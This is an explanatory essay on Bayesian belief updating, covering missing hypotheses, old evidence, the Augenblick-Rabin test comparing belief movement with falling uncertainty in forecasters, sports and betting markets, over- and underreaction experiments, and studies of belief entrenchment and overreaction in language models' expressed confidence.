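Credence can also fail to settle. Suppose your only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time, and it is actually fair. Both hypotheses diverge equally from the truth, and each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 4. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 8, which puts the odds at around 65,000 to 1 in favor of one of two equally bad hypotheses. With more tosses, the odds will swing to favor the other hypothesis, then back again, forever. By your own credences, such endless swings have probability zero, so they are another sign that your list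 of hypotheses is missing something.

### Hypotheses with no prior

Tossing the coin more times can't fix this, because leaving "fair" off the list gave it a prior of zero, which no observation can raise. If you had given it a prior of one in a billion, the 100 tosses would have made it about 10 times as probable as the 80% hypothesis.

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a prior of zero to anything that could be true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Vovk adopts a version in which a forecaster must give every possible sequence of observations a probability above zero. Meeting that requirement is not enough to protect you here, because your two hypotheses already gave every sequence of heads and tails a probability above zero.

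De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, notes that no Bayesian can include every possible truth in the prior, and credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with arguing that this is impossible even in theory. So a Bayesian needs some way to add hypotheses later.

One idea, which de Heide traces to the philosopher Abner Shimony, is to reserve some credence for "none of the above" and take the prior for any newly proposed hypothesis out of that reserve. The difficulty is deciding how probable an observation, such as 50 heads in 100 tosses, would be if none of your hypotheses were true. You could treat every chance of heads as equally plausible. A reserve of only 1% would then have become about 12 million times as probable as the 80% hypothesis, and the posterior alone would have revealed the problem. But this reserve covers only coins with a fixed chance of heads, so it would not help you notice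 alternating pairs.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed the idea into open-minded Bayesianism. In their "vocal" version, the reserve has a prior and a likelihood, but both are symbols without numerical values. The unknowns then appear in every posterior, and de Heide finds it unclear what they mean. The "silent" version has no explicit reserve, and all your credences are conditional on the truth being on the current list. When you add a hypothesis, you choose a credence p for it and multiply the other credences by 1 − p, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

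### Evidence you already had

Suppose a friend suggests, after you have seen the 100 tosses, that the coin is fair. You want to count the tosses as evidence for this, but you already know how they landed. If you are certain of the result, it has probability 1 under every hypothesis you consider, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and conditionalizing on the result changes nothing.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. By 1915, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein showed that year that general relativity accounted for the difference, and physicists considered this some of the best evidence for his theory. But if they were already certain of the shift, it's hard to see how it could raise their credence in the theory under Bayes' rule.

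A common answer is to use hypothetical priors, the credences you would have had if you hadn't known the evidence. *Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory* takes this approach to the existence of life, which everyone knew about long before anyone measured the physical constants. It describes the problem of old evidence as tricky but manageable, and expresses more concern about what likelihood to give to God's having created a finely tuned universe. Another answer is that the physicists learned something new in 1915 when they found that the theory implied the shift. This fits Hacking's complaint, repeated by Vovk, that Bayesian conditioning ignores the effort of thinking, which can change your mind without any new observation.

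For the coin, a hypothetical prior is easy to find. If you would have given "fair" a probability of 10% before the first toss, you give it 10% now and redo the calculation. But a hypothesis proposed after the tosses may fit the data well only because the data suggested it. Your friend could equally have suggested that somebody fixed the coin to produce exactly the sequence you saw, and the data would favor that hypothesis over even the fair coin by 100 bits. The prior you would have given it before the tosses would cancel that advantage, as it did for the stacked pack of cards, but it's hard to judge that prior honestly when you would never have had the idea without the data.

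De Heide shows that an open-minded Bayesian who keeps receiving new hypotheses tailored to the existing data may never converge on the truth, even when the truth is on the list. The proposed solution is a "forward-looking" rule, under which you give each new hypothesis a likelihood for the old evidence equal to the probability you gave that evidence, so the old evidence neither raises nor lowers its credence. If "fair" joins the list with a credence of 0.1 and the 80% hypothesis keeps 0.9, ten more tosses that split evenly will make their credences about equal.

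The rule protects you from hypotheses invented to fit, but it also makes you ignore 100 tosses that favored "fair" over "80%" by about 5 billion to 1. Under the same rule, Einstein's theory would have gained no support from explaining Mercury's orbit. Ignoring old evidence matters little with a coin, because you can toss it again. It matters much more when the old evidence is most of what you will ever have.

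### New hypotheses and the balance

Admitting new hypotheses can also make your credences drift in a way you can foresee. Suppose you use the silent version and give the 80% and 90% hypotheses a credence of 1/2 each. You think there is an even chance that somebody will propose a new hypothesis today, and you know you would give it 0.2. Your credence in the 80% hypothesis will either fall to 0.4 or stay at 0.5, for an average of 0.45.

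The 0.5 is the probability of 80% if one of two hypotheses is true, and the 0.4 is its probability if one of three is, so the change from 0.5 to 0.4 isn't quite the same as breaking the martingale property. With an explicit reserve of 0.2, you would start with 0.4 in each of the original hypotheses. The new hypothesis would take its credence from the reserve, and the original two would stay at 0.4.

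But a reserve keeps the balance only if you had also decided in advance how probable the reserve made each observation. If you hadn't, adding "fair" to the list and going back over the same 100 tosses can lower your credence in 80% from near certainty to about one in a billion. You couldn't have averaged over that possibility beforehand, because you hadn't thought of it. Lewis's betting argument doesn't rule out such a change, since his bookie has to know your plan for every item on a fixed list of things you might learn. Lewis accepted, in a remark Vovk quotes, that "we should sometimes respond to conceptual discoveries by revising our beliefs."

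## Do people, markets and language models update this way?

To check directly whether someone updates by Bayes' rule, you need to know their priors and likelihoods. An experimenter can supply both by drawing chips from bags with known contents, but nobody knows the right likelihoods for a disappointing opinion poll or a home run in the eighth inning. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only a record of the person's credences over time.

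They start from the idea that someone who changes her mind for good reasons must be learning something, and so should on average become more certain. They imagine a voter, Abigail, whose credence that the Republicans will win the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then up to 78%, then down to 44%. She has changed her mind a lot but is no closer to knowing who will win.

### Movement and uncertainty

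Augenblick and Rabin measure how far a credence has moved by squaring each change and adding the squares. Abigail's movement is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin measure the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Abigail's uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25.

If you update by Bayes' rule, your expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in your uncertainty. To prove this for one update, let p be your credence now and q your credence afterward.

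1. The movement is (q − p)².
2. The fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q).
3. Subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement. The q² terms cancel, which leaves (2p − 1)(p − q).
4. By the martingale property, q averages to p, so this difference averages to zero.

The same argument applies to every later update, so your expected total movement equals the expected total reduction in your uncertainty. If you will eventually learn the answer, your uncertainty ends at zero. Your expected total movement is then p(1 − p), where p is your starting credence, however the evidence arrives.

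Suppose you are about to see two tosses of a fair coin. You start with a credence of 1/4 in the hypothesis that both will land heads.

| Tosses | Your credence | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally probable, so your expected movement is a quarter of 12/16, or 3/16. Your starting uncertainty was 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16.

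A single record of someone's beliefs can cast doubt on their updating. If a Bayesian starts at 1/2 and will eventually learn the answer, their movement (the sum of their squared changes in belief) averages 0.25. Movement is never negative, so the chance that it reaches 5 is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the cutoff for this 5% bound can be lowered to about 2.07. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70% would exceed it.

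Too little movement is harder to detect. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and you think there is a 50% chance that he will get through the 100-day campaign without one. If he does, your credence rises from 50% to 100% in steps of less than a percentage point, for a total movement of about 0.003. If he doesn't, your credence drops to zero in one step, and your movement averages about 0.5. These average to 0.25, as they should, but someone who saw only your credences during a campaign without a gaffe might think you had been ignoring the news.

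Given many records, Augenblick and Rabin divide the average movement by the average fall in uncertainty. This ratio is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. The next table shows how some common mistakes change it. In the example, you start with a credence of 0.2 in some claim, and a witness who is right 80% of the time tells you whether it is true.

| Way of updating | Credence after "true" | Credence after "false" | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty | Ratio |
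|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Overreaction (square the likelihoods) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.138 | 0.098 | 1.4 |
| Underreaction (take their square roots) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.5 |
| Base-rate neglect (take the square root of the prior odds) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 3.5 |
| Confirmation bias (square the prior odds) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.2 |

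The pattern follows from the expression in step 3, which is positive on average when your credence tends to drift back toward 1/2 and negative when it tends to drift away. Overreaction and base-rate neglect both pull a credence of 0.2 upward on average, and the other two mistakes push it down. If you start at exactly 1/2, the expression is always zero, so the test can't detect a mistake in any rule.

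The test also can't distinguish a good Bayesian from someone who ignores all the news until the result comes out. Augenblick and Rabin see this as partly an advantage, because a Bayesian may have missed a piece of news.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Between 2011 and 2014, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked thousands of volunteers to forecast the probabilities of geopolitical events. The volunteers could revise their forecasts at any time and were paid for taking part, but not for accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to almost 600,000 of these forecasts, made by 3,408 volunteers about 291 events. The ratio was 1.20, so the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have.

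Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too. The correlation between the halves was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

Careless reporting could produce the same result. Suppose your credence stays at 60%, but you report 50% or 70% at random each time. Your reports then have an average movement of 0.02 per step, although your uncertainty hasn't changed. In general, random errors add twice their variance to the movement at each step. But for such errors to explain the whole excess, forecasters whose real credence was 50% would have to misreport it by about 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin think is implausible.

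They also tested the baseball website FanGraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. It bases the estimate on how often teams in similar situations won over the previous ten years or so. When Kevin Kouzmanoff of the San Diego Padres tied a 2008 game with a home run in the eighth inning, his team's estimate jumped from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over 11,753 games the ratio was 0.93, which means the estimates moved slightly too little. One possible reason is that baseball has changed since the older games. If leads have become safer, the estimates will be too close to 50% and will tend to drift away from it.

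Augenblick and Rabin note that the FanGraphs estimates are still well calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't guarantee good updating. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and every day a new witness who is right 80% of the time tells you whether it is. You forget the earlier witnesses and base each forecast only on that day's report. When you say 80%, the claim is true 80% of the time, so your forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But after a day at 80%, your next forecast averages only 61%, and you will keep jumping between 80% and 20% without ever becoming more certain.

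Their third dataset came from Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against one another on sports. A price there implies a probability, although it may not match any single person's credence. Across more than 280,000 events, the ratio was 1.046. Very small trades seemed to add noise, and the ratio fell to 1.012 once Augenblick and Rabin removed them. By sport, the ratio was 0.99 for basketball, 1.01 for soccer and 1.16 for American football.

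A ratio near 1 can hide errors that cancel out, as it does on Betfair, where prices move too much early in a game and too little near the end.

### Weak and strong evidence

The older experiments had suggested that people mostly underreact. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described a typical one. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is 97%, but most people say between 70% and 80%. Someone who answers 75% has used only about a third of the 4.9 bits of evidence in the draws. Edwards called this conservatism, and in 2019 the economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed the experiments and still found underreaction to be by far the more common error.

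By contrast, surveyed forecasters mostly overreact to news when predicting economic and financial variables, especially over long horizons (Bastianello and Imas, 2025, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*).

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) proposed that the strength of the evidence accounts for much of the difference. They noticed that hardly anyone had tested how people respond to really weak evidence. Benjamin's survey listed over 500 experimental conditions in which people judged between two hypotheses using this kind of evidence, and the evidence was never weaker than a chip with a 60% chance of coming from one bag and a 40% chance of coming from the other, which is about 0.6 bits.

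So they ran an online experiment with 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability. The decks had opposite mixtures of diamonds and spades, so if 55% of the green deck were diamonds, 45% of the purple deck were. Participants knew the mixtures, saw one card from the chosen deck, and gave the probability that it came from each deck. With even prior odds, the correct answer after seeing a diamond in this example is 55% for green.

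Participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, and the change came where the correct answer was about 64%. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. In bits, the weight that people gave to a card was about

0.96 × (correct weight)^0.76.

| Correct credence | Credence on the fitted curve | Correct weight in bits | Weight people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
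| 55% | 56.5% | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 64% | 64.1% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 75.6% | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 4.25 | 2.89 |

People treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were, although the resulting errors look small as credences. They weren't just avoiding the answer "50%," since 69 of the 72 people who saw a pair of decks that both had equal numbers of diamonds and spades answered exactly 50%.

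The same errors affected what people were willing to pay for. When they could buy cards before guessing, most bought at least one even when the correct credence would have been only 52.5% or 55%, too low to justify the price. When it would have been 73%, the best choice was to buy three cards, but 81% of people bought fewer.

People also gave several cards less weight than a single card that should have led to the same credence. Under a rule that is divisible in Cripps's sense, it wouldn't matter whether the evidence came from one card or three. (Everyone saw the single cards first, so they may just have become more cautious as the experiment went on.)

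In a later version under the same title, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) suggest that people know which way to update but are unsure how far. People who can't tell exactly how strong the evidence is may treat it as closer to typical strength, and so update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. In the card experiment, the errors were smaller among people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking, and both overreaction and underreaction shrank with practice.

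Augenblick and colleagues tested whether the pattern also appears where more money is at stake, using the Betfair prices again and adding options on the S&P 500, an index of American stocks. An option's payoff depends on the value of the index on a fixed date, so the prices of many options together imply a probability for each range of values. Nobody can measure the strength of each piece of news in these markets, so the researchers used the time remaining until the outcome as a substitute. Today's news is much weaker evidence about where the index will stand in three months than about where it will stand tomorrow.

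They divided each game and each option's life into 24 periods and compared the average movement in each period with the average fall in uncertainty. If prices followed Bayes' rule, the two would be equal in every period, so a line through the 24 points would pass through zero with a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.81 and 0.95 for five sports and 0.68 for the options, or 0.73 after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk. All the lines started above zero. Prices therefore moved too much when there was almost nothing to learn and too little when there was a lot. Option prices switched from moving too much to moving too little about ten trading days before expiry.

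This evidence is less direct than that from the card experiment, because the time remaining is only a rough guide to the strength of the news and a price combines many people's opinions. But it would be quite a coincidence if the same pattern appeared in five sports, a stock index and the card experiment for unrelated reasons.

Whether people overreact or underreact to evidence also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer the underlying state or to forecast a future outcome. People underreacted when inferring and overreacted when forecasting. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers an explanation based on attention, in which people who neglect one feature that affects the strength of the evidence overreact to weak evidence and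 underreact to strong evidence. Neglecting several features at once can break that pattern.

### What does a failed test show?

A mismatch between someone's movement and the fall in their uncertainty doesn't prove that they broke Bayes' rule, as *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows. In the proof of the balance, each possible observation is weighted by the person's own probability for it, while the test uses how often the observations actually occur. Someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly can therefore fail the test if their probabilities for the observations are wrong.

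Molavi imagines a large group of people who start with the same prior. An observer sees exactly how their later credences are distributed, but not how they expected the evidence to turn out. If there are finitely many hypotheses, the later credences are consistent with Bayes' rule unless somebody gives credence to a hypothesis that had a prior of zero. So if every hypothesis had a prior above zero, any distribution of later credences is consistent with the rule.

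Suppose a thousand people read a newspaper column about some claim, and all of them go from 50% to 90% credence in it. This can satisfy the martingale property even though they all moved in the same direction. Each reader may have thought that a column this persuasive was certain to appear if the claim was true and had only a 1/9 chance of appearing if it was false. Bayes' rule then takes them from 50% to 90%. They gave a 4/9 chance to seeing no such column, which would have dropped their credence to zero, so by their own probabilities the average was still 50%. If good columnists can write a persuasive column about anything, the readers had the wrong likelihoods but updated correctly on them.

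The same construction works in general. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) describes it as a prior that contains a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other set of credences. Those other credences are the ones people thought they might hold after seeing something that never in fact occurs. The condition does rule out some patterns when a quantity can be arbitrarily large, because later credences can't then give much more weight to extreme values than the prior did. The familiar requirement that the average posterior equals the prior follows only if you also assume that people have correct beliefs about how probable each observation is.

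A failed test therefore shows that someone was wrong either about how to update or about what evidence to expect, but you can't tell which from the record alone. In the earlier table, the person who squared the likelihoods of a witness who is right 80% of the time reached the same credences as a Bayesian who thinks the witness is right 94% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues similarly explain their card experiment by proposing that people misjudge the strength of the evidence.

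Forecasters who learn that their forecasts move too much could bring each one closer, on average, to their own next one by shifting it toward 50%, whatever the cause of the error. But to fix the error itself, they would need to know its cause, because practice with Bayes' rule won't help someone who trusts unreliable witnesses.

### Language models

*Martingale Score*, from December 2025, looks for predictable changes in the opinions that language models express while reasoning. It covers six models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered forecasting questions, judged opinions posted on the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how confident it sounded. "Credence" here means only this expressed confidence.

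The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in credence from the credence before it. Bayes' rule with correct likelihoods would give a slope of zero. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise further than low ones, and the study's term for this is belief entrenchment. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. The slope averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for paper review and 0.10 for r/ChangeMyView. With a slope of 0.10, a model that starts at 80% gains on average 5 percentage points more at each step than one that starts at 30%.

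Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none of the 18 differed reliably from zero. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, but the study found no such link for paper review.

As with people, a positive slope doesn't prove that a model broke Bayes' rule. A model that consistently overestimated the strength of its own arguments could also produce a positive slope.

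*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in scientific decisions. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments in search of the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction. They saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge model estimated from the five models' reasoning how probable they considered each option for each ingredient or setting.

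Before interpreting these estimates, Akke and colleagues had to deal with the judge's errors. Random errors inflate movement, as they do for careless human forecasters, and also distort the slope. If the judge overestimates one credence by chance, its next reading will probably be lower, so high readings will seem to predict falls.

To show how much this matters, they simulated an agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, then added random errors to its credences. The agent appeared to overreact on both measures. Its slope was −0.035 instead of zero, and its movement exceeded the fall in its uncertainty by 0.024 per step.

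They corrected the slope by comparing each change with an earlier reading, whose error doesn't affect the change. For movement, they estimated the noise from how strongly consecutive changes reversed each other, then subtracted it. With these corrections, both measures for the simulated agent were indistinguishable from zero. The movement correction may also remove some real overreaction, since a model that overreacts and then corrects itself produces the same kind of reversal.

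After the corrections, the language models still overreacted to new results, whether their instructions named the chemicals, gave only their properties, or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and trees. The first results moved their credences about three times as much as later ones did.

The judge's errors can't easily explain why the two studies disagree. Independent errors lower the slope, so they would have hidden some of the entrenchment in *Martingale Score* instead of creating it. Akke and colleagues point to a difference between the tasks. The models in *Martingale Score* mostly reasoned from what they already believed, while those choosing experiments received new data at every step. A model could entrench its opinion when it has only its own reasoning and still give too much weight to a few noisy measurements.
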